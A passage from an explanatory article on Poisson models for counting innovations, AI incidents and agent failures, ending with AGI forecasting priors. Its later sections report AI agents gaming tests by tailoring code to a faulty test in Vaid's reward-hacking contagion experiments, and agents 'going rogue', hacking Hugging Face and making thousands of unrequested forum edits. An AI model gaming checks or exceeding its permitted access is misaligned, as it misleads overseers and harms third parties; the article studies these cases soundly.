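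A technology record might list the same release twice, once as a preview and again as a full launch. Entering every event twice doubles the variance-to-mean ratio and multiplies the Laplace statistic, z, by √2. The invented record's three-year z would rise from 1.31 to 1.85, which is significant at the 5% level, even though no new evidence was added. If each launch produces k entries, dividing z by √k corrects for this.

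Rounded dates create gaps of zero between events, which a Poisson process almost never produces. *Are Call Center and Hospital Arrivals Well Modeled by Nonhomogeneous Poisson Processes?* reports that arrivals at a bank's call centre and a hospital emergency department at first failed a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test partly for this reason. The analysis had also treated the rate as constant over intervals in which it changed too much, and had pooled data with different rates. Once these problems were corrected, the arrivals were consistent with a Poisson process with a changing rate. Forecasters who know only the day of each release can add a random fraction of a day to each date before testing the gaps.

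Running many tests makes a false alarm more likely. If a forecaster runs six independent tests at the 5% level on a true Poisson record, the chance that at least one fails is 26%. Tests on the same record overlap, so the real figure is usually lower, but each alternative window or definition of an event adds another chance of a false alarm. To guard against this, the forecaster can divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.8% for six. The invented record's four-year trend, at 0.5%, would still count as significant, but its variance, at 5.3%, would not.

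## Have past innovations followed a Poisson process?

Economists have applied tests like these to the dates of major industrial innovations since the eighteenth century, a much longer record than AI forecasters have. A Poisson process with a constant rate does not fit that record. The rate rose slowly over two centuries, and the yearly counts vary more than a rising rate alone can explain. Economists still disagree about whether periods of frequent innovation come at predictable times.

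The dispute began with *Business Cycles* (1939), in which the economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that industrial economies grow in waves of about 50 years, and that radical innovations such as the railway start each upswing. Simon Kuznets objected a year later that Schumpeter had neither shown that such innovations bunch together nor explained why they would. In *Long Waves*, a survey of the debate, Silverberg (2003) points out that Schumpeter's theory did not require bunching, because a single innovation could start a boom if it was radical enough, and it would naturally attract imitators. Later economists mostly tested a different claim, that unrelated radical innovations bunch in time.

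### Mensch's clusters and Kleinknecht's waves

The events in this debate are "basic innovations", new products or processes that can open up whole industries. Kleinknecht (1987), in *Are there Schumpeterian Waves of Innovations?*, contrasts people who introduced better horse-drawn cars with people who replaced them with railways. A basic innovation is dated by its first commercial use, which may come decades after its invention.

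Gerhard Mensch argued in 1975 that basic innovations cluster in the depths of depressions, such as those of the 1880s and 1930s. He reasoned that firms have little reason to risk money on untried inventions while existing products sell well, but have no better option once profits collapse. In support, he found that inventions were spread more randomly over time than innovations. Clark, Freeman and Soete objected in 1981 that his main source, a 1958 collection, dealt more with inventions than with innovations and was never meant to be a representative sample.

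Kleinknecht accepted much of this criticism. Other lists contained more innovations from the early years of economic upswings than Mensch's did, so Kleinknecht replaced the narrow clusters with broad waves that run about 12 years ahead of the economy. Kleinknecht dated slow economic growth to 1873–1893 and 1913–1939, and faster growth to 1893–1913 and 1939–1974. Moving those dates back 12 years makes 1881–1901 and 1927–1962 the busy periods for innovation, and 1861–1881 and 1901–1927 the quiet ones.

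Kleinknecht pooled three lists of basic innovations and compared busy periods with quiet ones using a t-test, which compares the difference between two averages with the scatter in the data. The difference was statistically significant, and it remained so with leads of 10 or 15 years. Kleinknecht found very little evidence of waves before the middle of the nineteenth century.

Solomou had run a similar test on much the same events in 1986 and found a pattern close to chance. Kleinknecht attributes the disagreement mainly to how the years were divided, because Solomou had used Mensch's narrow cluster periods to test van Duijn's list, which showed broad waves.

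### What would chance alone produce?

Silverberg objects that these t-tests assume normally distributed data, whereas innovations that do not cluster follow a Poisson process, with a constant or changing rate. Silverberg calls this error "fatal", but it is probably the least of the tests' problems, because the average of 20 or more yearly counts is close to normal even when the counts are Poisson.

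The upward trend matters more. If innovations became 1% more frequent every year, the average rate would be about 22% higher in 1881–1901 than in 1861–1881, and about 35% higher in 1927–1962 than in 1901–1927, even without waves. But a rising trend can't explain a fall, so the quiet period after 1901 is better evidence for Kleinknecht's waves than either busy period.

The most serious problem is that Kleinknecht chose his periods according to the state of the economy. Suppose innovations follow a Poisson process with a constant rate, averaging 40 every 20 years. The standard deviation is 6.3, so some 20-year periods will have more innovations than others by chance. If a boom follows each of the busier periods, an economist who looks for booms and then counts the innovations before them will compare periods averaging about 45 innovations with periods averaging about 35. The counts do differ,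 but by no more than chance would produce at a constant rate.

In 1993, Silverberg and Lehnert built a computer model in which innovations arrive as a Poisson process with a constant rate, and firms invest in each new technology in proportion to its profits. Because technologies take decades to spread, the simulated economy speeds up and slows down over periods of roughly 40 to 60 years. Silverberg (2005), in *When is a Wave a Wave?*, reports that anyone who dated the long waves in this economy would find a strong correlation with innovation. They would even seem to confirm that depressions trigger innovations, although in the model the economy does not influence innovations.

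Kleinknecht's result could therefore be evidence that innovations cause booms but not that innovations cluster. To find out whether they cluster, we need a test that uses only the dates of the innovations.

### A slow trend and some leftover bunching

Silverberg and Lehnert ran such tests on several lists in the same 1993 paper. They found that the rate of basic innovations grew by 0.5% to 1% a year, depending on the list, so it took 70 to 140 years to double. Removing this trend greatly reduced the overdispersion in the counts, but what remained was still significant.

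Growth this slow hardly affects a forecast from a short record. If the rate grows 1% a year, the current rate is only about 10% above the average over a 20-year record, but 2.3 times the average over a 200-year record. The rate of AI releases has recently been doubling every year or two, so it reaches 2.3 times the average in a record of only about three to six years.

In *Breaking the waves*, Silverberg and Verspagen (2003) examined the remaining bunching with a new series. They merged van Duijn's list with one by Haustein and Neuwirth, counting innovations on both lists once and using the earlier date when the dates differed. They left out Kleinknecht's own list because it covered too short a period. The merged series counts the innovations in each year from 1764 to 1976, with yearly counts ranging from 0 to 8.

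Their method, Poisson regression, fits a curve to the rate instead of to the counts. A second-order trend has the form

ln λ(t) = a + bt + ct²

where λ(t) is the expected number of innovations in year t. In a Poisson model, the variance of the count in that year is also λ(t). In the negative binomial alternative it is

λ(t) × (1 + αλ(t))

and α measures the extra scatter. One way to produce this scatter is to multiply each year's rate by a random number drawn afresh from a gamma distribution with a mean of 1. The gamma-Poisson forecast instead draws a single rate for all years.

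The negative binomial model with a second-order trend fitted significantly better than a Poisson model with the same trend. It also fitted better than Poisson models with more flexible trends, so changes in the average rate that the simpler trend missed do not fully explain the bunching.

Silverberg and Verspagen defined and tested different versions of "clustering". In the weakest version, the counts are merely overdispersed. A stronger version requires persistence, meaning that a busy year makes the following years busier, as it would if innovations had knock-on effects. The version that long-wave theorists need requires bursts at regular intervals. Silverberg and Verspagen found evidence only for overdispersion, and concluded that economists who attribute long waves to clusters of innovations had "stretched the statistical evidence too far".

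The lack of persistence is fairly informative. With 213 yearly counts, a simple correlation between successive years would be significant at about 0.14, so strong persistence would probably have shown up. Weak persistence could have been missed, especially if many of the dates are wrong by a few years.

### Wider ranges, but no better timing

Overdispersion without persistence has a limited effect on forecasts. The table shows the standard deviation of the number of innovations for an average of 3 a year and an illustrative α of 0.2.

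| How the rate behaves | One year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.7 | 5.5 |
| New random multiplier every year | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| One random multiplier for the whole decade | 2.2 | 14.5 |

Silverberg and Verspagen's results support something like the middle row, where the range is about a quarter wider than a Poisson range over both one year and ten. The chance of a year with eight or more innovations rises from 1.2% to 3.9%, and the chance of a year with none rises from 5% to 9.5%. But good and bad years mostly cancel out over a decade. If busy periods persisted, as in the last row, a ten-year forecast would need a range more than twice as wide.

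Without persistence from year to year, neither a burst nor a quiet spell is a reason to expect a burst the next year. A gamma-Poisson forecaster would overreact to a burst. After 15 innovations in five years, the forecaster would predict 3.2 for the sixth year. If eight then occurred, the forecast for the seventh would rise to 4, although much of that rise may come from a random multiplier that applied only to the sixth year.

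The amount of bunching also depends on how major an innovation must be to count. Patent counts, which include mostly small improvements, are relatively smooth, while counts of radical innovations fluctuate widely. Silverberg and Verspagen, in *A Percolation Model of Innovation in Complex Technology*, offer an explanation based on percolation theory, the mathematics of how connected paths form in a random grid. Each point on the grid represents a technology, and an advance that completes a path can open up several others at once. According to Silverberg's survey, innovations in the model cluster more when only the more radical ones are counted. If AI research works similarly, forecasters of headline breakthroughs should allow for more scatter, relative to the number expected, than forecasters of every published improvement.

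### Are there cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years?

De Groot and Franses (2005) reached a very different conclusion in *Cycles in basic innovations*. Using Silverberg and Verspagen's series, they reported five overlapping cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. If these cycles are real, forecasters could predict periods of frequent innovation decades ahead.

Their model adds waves to a steadily growing Poisson rate:

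ln λ(t) = α₀ + α₁t + Σ [β₁ sin(2πt/C) + β₂ cos(2πt/C)]

Each cycle has a length C, and the two coefficients set its height and the timing of its peaks. The fitted trend grows by about 1% a year, in line with the earlier estimates, from roughly 0.3 innovations a year in 1764 to just under 3 in 1976. To find the cycles, de Groot and Franses fitted the model 66 times, each time with a single cycle of a different length. They then put the five lengths that fitted best into one model.

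Two of the five cycles, those of 13 years (p = 11%) and 34 years (p = 34%), are not significant even in that model. The other three have p-values of 0.8% for 5 years, 0.5% for 24 years and 0.01% for 61 years, but these are not corrected for the search through 66 cycle lengths. Cycles of 60 and 61 years are almost the same, so the search amounts to fewer than 66 separate tests. Even if it amounts to only 25, the 5% threshold falls to 0.2%, and only the 61-year cycle is significant.

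Overdispersion weakens the case for that cycle too, because it makes p-values calculated from a Poisson model too small. With a variance 1.5 times the mean, the p-value for the 61-year cycle would rise from 0.01% to about 0.2%, which is borderline after allowing for the search. De Groot and Franses also used a straight line for the logarithm of the rate, while Silverberg and Verspagen found that a curve fitted better. If the trend is actually curved, a model with a straight line can easily mistake the curvature for a very long cycle.

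The record also contains only three and a half repetitions of a 61-year cycle. Kleinknecht, who believes in the waves, concedes that no statistical test can prove they recur regularly when there are so few, and that the argument for regularity needs a convincing theory of what causes the turning points. De Groot and Franses found no stable link between innovation and the economy that could provide such a theory. Innovation was lowest at the low points of the economic wave between 1750 and 1850 but peaked at those points from 1883 to 1970, so a forecaster relying on the earlier pattern would have predicted the opposite of what happened in the later period.

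If the 61-year cycle continued beyond the data, it peaked around 2002 and will reach its low around 2032, which would make the mid-2020s a poor time for basic innovations. That prediction is hard to reconcile with recent progress in AI, although historians may need decades to decide which of today's products count as basic innovations.

Silverberg's 2005 paper suggests why people so often find 50-year waves in economic statistics. Many economic series fluctuate on every time scale, with larger swings over longer periods. The strongest apparent cycle in such a series tends to be about half as long as the record, so 100 to 150 years of data will seem to contain a cycle of 50 to 75 years. This can't directly explain the 61-year cycle in innovations, because the innovation record covers 213 years and half of that is about 106. But it makes the economic waves weaker independent evidence for the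 innovation cycle.

Schumpeter's hypothesis still has defenders. Kleinknecht and van der Panne (2006), in *Who was right?*, revisited his dispute with Kuznets, reanalysed several economists' lists and argued for rehabilitating the idea of innovation clusters. Silverberg and Verspagen also think that innovations bunch more than a simple Poisson process allows, so the two pairs disagree less than it sounds. The difference that matters to a forecaster is whether the timing of the bunches is predictable, and there is only weak evidence that it is.

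### How much depends on who made the list?

The economists who compiled these lists often disagreed about what belonged on them. Kleinknecht's three sources, by Mensch, van Duijn, and Haustein and Neuwirth, have 133, 158 and 170 entries. These 461 entries cover only 311 different innovations, so at least 161 innovations, more than half, appear on just one list. The later compilers knew Mensch's list, so the three are not fully independent. The two later lists were compiled independently of each other and overlap only modestly.

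Kleinknecht counted an innovation once for each list it appeared on, to give more weight to those that more compilers agreed on. This weighting alone creates overdispersion. Even if the 311 innovations had arrived as a perfect Poisson process and the lists had agreed on every date, the variance of the weighted yearly counts would be between 1.65 and 1.98 times their mean, depending on how many innovations appear on all three lists. The t-test can allow for this because it uses the observed variance. But the lists often date the same innovation a few years apart, which can make a single event look like a small cluster, and the t-test does not allow for that.

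Kleinknecht's waves don't depend entirely on the weighting. A similar pattern appeared after Kleinknecht dropped every innovation found on only one list, and again after leaving out Mensch's list. But neither check would remove biases that all the compilers share. For example, they may all know more about some decades than others, or have relied on the same histories of technology.

The slow upward trend could be partly due to such a bias. Compilers probably remember recent innovations better than those of the eighteenth century, much as the list of Zynga's top 20 games probably favoured newer ones. But the latest innovations may be undercounted, because it can take decades to recognise that an innovation was important. A list compiled around 1980 could easily miss some from the 1960s and 1970s, and a forecaster would then see a slowdown that never happened. Lists of AI breakthroughs may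 have the same gap in their latest years if they include only results that have already proved influential.

Dating an innovation also takes judgement. Kleinknecht gives the example of the steamship, which one list dates from its first commercial success and another from the first Atlantic crossing. Random errors of a few years spread out any real burst, so the true bunching may be stronger than it appears in the data. But if compilers tended to assign uncertain cases to round years such as 1880 or 1935, they would exaggerate the bunching, with too many innovations in those years and too few in the years around them. The counts would then be overdispersed, but busy years would not tend to follow one another. Silverberg and Verspagen found this pattern. The data would also show a spurious cycle of exactly five years. Anyone with the original lists could check for this preference by counting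 how many dates end in 0 or 5.

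## Do AI incidents and agent failures fit a Poisson model?

Databases of AI incidents depend on their compilers even more than lists of innovations do, because an incident is recorded only if someone notices and reports it. Some of these records look roughly Poisson when each incident is counted once, on the date it happened. Others contain a jump in the rate, or clusters caused by how companies search for and publish incidents. Experiments also show that misbehaviour can spread between AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, so incidents may depend on one another even when reporting is complete.

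### Risk, use and reporting

A count of reported incidents combines the risk per use, the amount of use and the chance that an incident reaches the record. If incidents follow a Poisson process and each has the same independent chance of reaching the record, the reported incidents also follow a Poisson process, with a rate of

λ = r × E × q

Here r is the number of incidents per unit of use, E is the exposure (the amount of activity in which an incident could occur), and q is the share of incidents that someone reports.

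The counts alone don't show whether use, risk per use or reporting has changed. The invented record of 1, 2, 4 and 8 events could come from a product whose use doubles every year while the risk per use stays the same. It could also come from a steady 10 incidents a year, if the share that people report rises from 10% to 20%, 40% and 80%. The expected count for the fifth year is 16 if use keeps doubling, but if better reporting caused the rise, it can't exceed 10 because only 10 incidents happen each year.

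Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn that databases built from news stories contain too many dramatic events reported in English and too few slow, diffuse harms. Mandatory reporting does little to correct this, because reports under the European Union's AI Act go to several authorities that have no duty to publish them, and California's law covers only a few developers and the most serious incidents.

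One database entry can also cover a single case or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the public AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person, and twelve for 2025. Six of the twelve described individual cases, while others were safety tests or summaries covering many users. Entries therefore rose sixfold and individual cases threefold, but the estimated number of conversations rose at least 5,000-fold. Even the threefold rise could be due to chance. If the expected number of individual cases were the same in both years, at least six of the eight would fall in 2025 14% of the time.

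### Self-driving cars

Companies that test self-driving cars in California must report every collision within ten days and declare the miles driven, which offers a rare chance to check a news-based record against a fuller one. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with the AI Incident Database, which had 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. The two monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12. Allowing for a two-month delay in news coverage raised it to 0.20, which was still not significant.

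Some mismatch is unavoidable when the news covers few collisions. If collisions averaged 10 a month with a standard deviation of 5, and journalists picked up 8% of them at random, the correlation between the two records would be 0.42. The actual correlation is well below that, so news coverage was probably far from a random sample. The database also includes incidents outside California.

Abraham and colleagues then sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", according to how high the count was and whether it was rising. The two records were in the same phase in 15.3% of 85 months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. (They date the comparison from January 2019 to February 2025, which is only 74 months.) This result makes the database look slightly worse than it is. The database contained no incidents in 46 of the months, which put those months in a phase that never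 occurred in the California record. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times, compared with about 8 expected by chance.

The news-based record also did not show one of the clearest changes in the real collision rate. When Cruise suspended its self-driving cars in October 2023, its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But the database's incident count rose in the following months because the accident that led to the suspension had attracted so much coverage.

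Counting incidents per mile can also change the apparent trend. From December 2020 to November 2024, the database recorded 39 incidents while cars drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, or 1.67 per million miles. The raw count was flat, but the rate per million miles fell by 0.023 a month, or 1.1 over the four years. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that incidents continued because cars drove more, not because driving became more dangerous. The evidence is weak, because a trend at least that strong would appear by chance about 27% of the time.

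When counted by date of incident, the 75 incidents are close to Poisson. The monthly counts had a mean of 0.62 and a variance of 0.75, a ratio of 1.2, and a negative binomial model fitted barely better than a Poisson one. The same study also gives a variance 12 to 14 times the mean, which seems to come from counts by date of report. The database holds 565 news reports on the 75 incidents, and counting every report inflates the ratio, just as counting every model in a launch does. If incidents were Poisson and each had 7.5 reports, the ratio would be 7.5, and uneven coverage would raise it further. The trend also depends on the date used, rising by date of incident and falling by date of report.

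A nearly Poisson database doesn't show that the collisions themselves were independent, because random sampling hides clustering. If the full counts have a variance-to-mean ratio of D and a share q of events reaches the record at random, the recorded counts have a ratio of

1 + q(D − 1)

In the example above, D is 25/10 = 2.5 and q is 0.08, so the record would have a ratio of 1.12.

Abraham and colleagues call their own statistical method, and all similar ones, "inadequate for risk determinations". They recommend that experts interpret the counts using what they know about each technology. To demonstrate this, they used the database to identify Waymo's arrival in California, Cruise's arrival and Cruise's exit as the points when the risk changed. But they already knew this history, so the exercise is weak evidence of how well experts would do with an unfamiliar technology.

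### Deepfakes

Deepfakes, realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI, produced a very different record. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers estimated exposure from the popularity of eight open-source deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. They measured popularity by the "stars" users gave each tool, halving each star's weight every two years. Their model also included a curved time trend and internet searches for "deepfake", a measure of public attention.

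A Poisson version of this model left too much scatter, with a dispersion ratio of 1.85 where a good fit would give about 1. The paper therefore used a negative binomial model, in which α again measures the extra scatter. Although an α of 0.5 fitted the data considerably better, the paper set it to 1.5 to leave enough variation for the next step, a search for change-points in the difference between actual and expected incidents. The search found a lasting jump in March 2022. Incidents averaged 0.2 to 0.3 a month before that date and 6.5 after it.

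The jump appeared for every value of α tested between 0.5 and 2, so it doesn't depend on the questionable choice of α. Its date is less certain, because a more sensitive search setting found a gradual rise from October 2021 and the main jump in January 2023, when the raw counts also surged.

A gamma-Poisson forecast with a constant rate would be far too low for recent deepfake incidents. The time-invariant Laplace rule gives 297/103, or about 2.9 incidents a month, but the last eight months averaged 13.2. Deepfake tools had also become much more popular, so the number of incidents relative to estimated exposure was back near its long-run average in those months. The higher monthly count alone therefore doesn't show that the tools had become more dangerous. The exposure comparison depends on GitHub stars tracking actual use.

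### Late reports and batches

Incident counts for recent months are always too low, because some incidents have not reached the database yet. The self-driving incidents took an average of 170 days to appear. Deepfake incidents since 2021 took an average of 17 days, and half appeared within a day. The usual correction divides each recent count by the share of incidents that normally appear within the time elapsed. Abraham and colleagues let this correction multiply the latest month's deepfake count by up to five. The correction removes the false decline but makes the counts more variable, since multiplying a Poisson count by five makes its variance five times its mean.

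Companies can also publish many incidents at once. OpenAI disclosed six cases of misbehaving agents on September 16, 2026 (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). They were the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By October 16 the company had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. It rated two of the latest four "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

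Ten of these cases were published on just two occasions. Sorting them by date of incident removes that bunching, but the concentration in May and June could still be misleading. CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies* reports that OpenAI found further cases during a review it started after one of its agents hacked the platform Hugging Face in July. One incident can thus make others more likely to be discovered without having caused them.

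Suppose that a company's agents misbehave five times a month all year. Staff review two months closely and find 80% of the cases from them, but they find only 10% of the cases from the rest of the year. The record would show eight cases in those two months and five in the other ten, although the true rate never changed. To rule out uneven detection as the cause of an apparent cluster, a forecaster would need to know which periods the company had searched and how thoroughly.

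Selective disclosure can also hide clusters. OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German coding forum, starting in mid-May. The company chose not to disclose this because it was "similar to" cases it had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. If a company published only new kinds of misbehaviour, it would leave out the repeated incidents needed to test for clustering.

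### Does cheating spread between agents?

Experiments avoid these reporting problems because the researcher sees every agent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, with 20,111 agents, on whether agents copy one another's cheating. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions prohibited tailoring code to the tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test.

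The clearest evidence of contagion comes from experiments that changed only what agents saw of their teammates' work. Adding one cheat marked "accepted" to the shared record raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 58% for its newer GPT-5.6 Terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

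Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent could see the previous round's code from six neighbours. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round, 64 always submitted honest code, and the other 191 were free to choose. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The share of cheaters grew from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings.

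The gap between 44% and 2% probably overstates how much the agents copied one another. In the first round after the planted cheat, about 21 of the 191 agents in each network (11%) cheated, but only six could see the planted cheater's code, so most of the 21 must have had another reason. One possible reason is seeing honest neighbours fail the test, which raised cheating from 0% to 14% in a separate experiment where no cheat was visible. Every agent also faced the same faulty test, and this common cause could produce many cheats without any copying.

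In the last round of the first problem, silent networks averaged about 57 cheaters, but on a second problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated. A forecaster who gave every agent the same independent 15% chance of cheating would expect 29 per network, with a standard deviation of 5, and would be far off on both problems. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they show how cheating spreads once it starts but don't measure how often it starts in practice.

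### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

The best evidence for a Poisson-like model comes from failures within single tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, reanalysed METR's data on how often agents complete software and reasoning tasks of different lengths. He found that a constant failure rate explained the results about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter fewer. The rate is per minute that a human would need for the task, an example of operational time. If an agent completes half of all tasks that take people h minutes, its chance of completing a task of t minutes is

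2^(−t/h)

If an AI agent fails at a constant rate, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed half of the tasks that took people 59 minutes. A constant rate implies that it would complete 80% of those that took 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, and the difference is within the margin of error. We would expect a constant rate if a task consisted of many equally risky steps and any failure ended the attempt. If each step had a 99% chance of success, the chance of completing them all would fall below one half at 69 steps.

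Later analysis led Ord to accept in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the failure rate probably isn't constant. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale and k sets how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is lower. Every model had a k below 1, with the leading ones between 0.6 and 0.9, and people had a k of about 0.37.

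The difference is largest when a task requires high reliability. For an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks, a constant rate implies 99% success on tasks of up to 52 seconds. With a k of 0.6, the limit is 3 seconds. The data aren't enough to determine the limit for 99% success, since METR's own curve fits about as well as the Weibull and, by Ord's calculation, gives a limit 20 times as long.

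Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a failure rate can fall across many tasks without falling within any one of them. Suppose that an agent fails at a constant rate of 2 an hour on half of all tasks and 0.2 an hour on the other half. It completes 48% of one-hour tasks and 34% of two-hour tasks. This means that 52% of attempts fail in the first hour but only 28% of the survivors fail in the second, because the survivors are mostly working on easier tasks. The forecast hazard in a gamma-Poisson model falls during a quiet period for the same reason. Someone who assumed that all tasks were equally hard would wrongly conclude that the agent's failure rate falls as it works on a task.

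Running the same task twice can help separate these explanations. In the example, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed is 34%, the same as the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. The two chances are equal for any mixture of constant rates, provided that long and short tasks have the same mix of difficulty. If the rate rises during a task, two successes on the one-hour task are more likely than one success on the two-hour task. In Zhao's main analysis of METR's newer data, this pattern was clear for nine of the ten best models, which suggests a rising rate. But it was clear for none of the ten when Zhao used only tasks whose length was measured by timing people.

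Even the repeated runs rest on the assumption that the early steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one, which can be false. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic, using the small open model Qwen3-8B. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. So long tasks can fail more often because their length makes every step harder. METR's data record only whether each attempt succeeded, so they can't show whether the failure rate falls, stays constant or rises during a task.

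For many forecasts this doesn't matter. Any curve that fits well at two hours can be used to estimate the chance that an agent will complete a typical two-hour task. But someone deciding whether to keep checking an agent that has worked for an hour without trouble needs to know the failure rate within the task.

### Mistakes that follow mistakes

A constant rate could describe the first serious mistake in a run, but it would describe the full set of mistakes poorly. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined 1,122 runs in which an agent made at least one mistake. These runs averaged 6.2 mistakes each (6,967 in total), and 69.5% of the runs never recovered. A forecaster who treated each mistake as separate evidence about how often runs go wrong would, by the rule for bursts, make the uncertainty range too narrow by a factor of at least √6.2, or about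 2.5.

Some of these mistakes probably cause others. In results that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews, a coding agent's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Difficult files could explain that gap, because they make both the first failure and the next one more likely. A stronger test in the same review inserted false answers into a model's history, and the model's later accuracy fell. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimated that 20% to 48% of failures on three agent benchmarks resembled an agent repeating its earlier errors.

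Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, found that data on earlier incidents improved predictions of later ones in held-out coding-agent logs. The improvement could come from contagion, in which one incident makes another more likely, or from some sessions being harder throughout. Either way, the number of sessions that go wrong and the number of mistakes in each need separate forecasts, as do the number of launches and the number of models in each.

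## Can effort or exposure replace calendar time?

Forecasters can count units of a measurable input instead of years if the rate of events is proportional to that input, as in accidents per mile driven or agent failures per minute of human work. The rate per unit can then stay constant even while the number of events per year rises quickly. This works well when the input is exposure, because driving twice as many miles creates about twice as many chances of an accident. It works less well for research, where forecasters disagree about which input to count and whether later units contribute as much as earlier ones.

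### Counting effort instead of years

Operational time is measured in cumulative effort or exposure instead of calendar time. If people put in u(t) units of effort per year at time t, and each unit produces c events on average, then the rate is c × u(t) events per year, and the expected number of events between two dates is c times the total effort between them. If the events are also independent, they form a homogeneous Poisson process in cumulative effort, U, even if effort varies over the years.

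The time-invariant Laplace rule, (1 + t/T)^−(S+1), therefore applies with effort in place of years, so T is the effort so far and t is the effort in the forecast period.

Suppose the 1, 2, 4 and 8 events in the invented record came from 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of effort, for a total of 15 events in 15 units. If people put in 16 units in the fifth year, the forecast has a mean of 16 units × 16/15 events per unit = 17.1 events, with a standard deviation of 5.9. The calendar forecast was 4 events, and continued doubling would give an expected 16.

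The forecaster now has to predict effort as well. If the fifth year is equally likely to bring 8 or 24 units of effort, the mean is still 17.1 but the standard deviation rises to 10.6. Replacing calendar time with effort also doesn't remove clustering, since a new tool that makes dozens of problems solvable at once will produce a burst whichever measure is used.

### Units or doublings?

For example, a field might have spent ten years on a research goal without reaching it. Cumulative effort started at 1 unit and doubled every year to 1,024 units, and next year will add another 1,024. If every unit has the same chance of success, the rule gives a 1 − (1 + 1024/1024)^−1 = 50% chance of success next year.

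Now suppose that every doubling of effort has the same chance of success. The field has failed for ten doublings and will complete one more next year, so the chance of success next year is 1 − (1 + 1/10)^−1 = 9%. Counting calendar years gives the same answer, because effort doubled once a year.

The two clocks differ in how quickly returns to effort diminish. On the first, a researcher's work adds as much progress in year ten as in year one. On the second, going from 512 units of effort to 1,024 adds only as much as going from 1 to 2, so each later unit adds far less. On an intermediate clock, where progress is proportional to the square root of cumulative effort, the chance of the event next year is 29%.

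The ten failures are evidence against the first clock, which would have given a 50% chance of success every year. On that clock, the probability of nine more failures after the first year is 1 in 512, compared with 1 in 10 on the doublings clock. A forecaster who gave the two clocks equal weight after the first year should now give the first a weight of 2%, which makes the combined forecast for next year 9.9%.

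### Davidson's forecast of AGI

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the most detailed use of this method in AI. It estimates the chance that someone will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of 2036. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The forecast uses only the inputs to AI research, the history of other technologies, and the fact that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020. It deliberately leaves out any evidence about how AI works or how capable it has become.

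Davidson starts with Laplace's rule. The field of AI began at a Dartmouth College conference in 1956, so by 2020 there had been 64 years without AGI. Under the rule, the chance of 16 more years without it is 65/81, or about 80%, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 20%.

But applied in 1956, before any failures, the same rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Few people would believe that of any ambitious project, and a forecast that starts too high is still too high after 64 failures. Shorter trials make this worse. Monthly trials raise the ten-year chance to 99%, and the time-invariant rule makes success in that period practically certain. The time-invariant rule also gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

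Davidson's remedy is to choose the first-trial probability directly. Call it 1/N. A second number, the virtual successes v, sets how firmly the forecaster holds that initial belief. After n failed trials, the chance that the next one succeeds is

1 / (N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2 and v = 1. Davidson's central choice is N = 300 and v = 1, which gives a probability of 1/364 for 2021 and 4.2% for the whole period to 2036. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 is equivalent to adding 299 imaginary failures to the record. In gamma terms, this choice replaces the flat prior with one of shape 1 and inverse scale 300. The Laplace formula gives the same 4.2% with T = 364 instead of 64.

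Suppose that the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 100 trials fail. If v, the number of virtual successes, is 10, the estimate falls only to 1/110. If v is 1, it falls to 1/200, and if v is 0.1, it falls to 1/1,100. Davidson finds the first of these updates too small and the last too large, and prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1. Within that range, the choice of v makes little difference to the calendar-year forecast.

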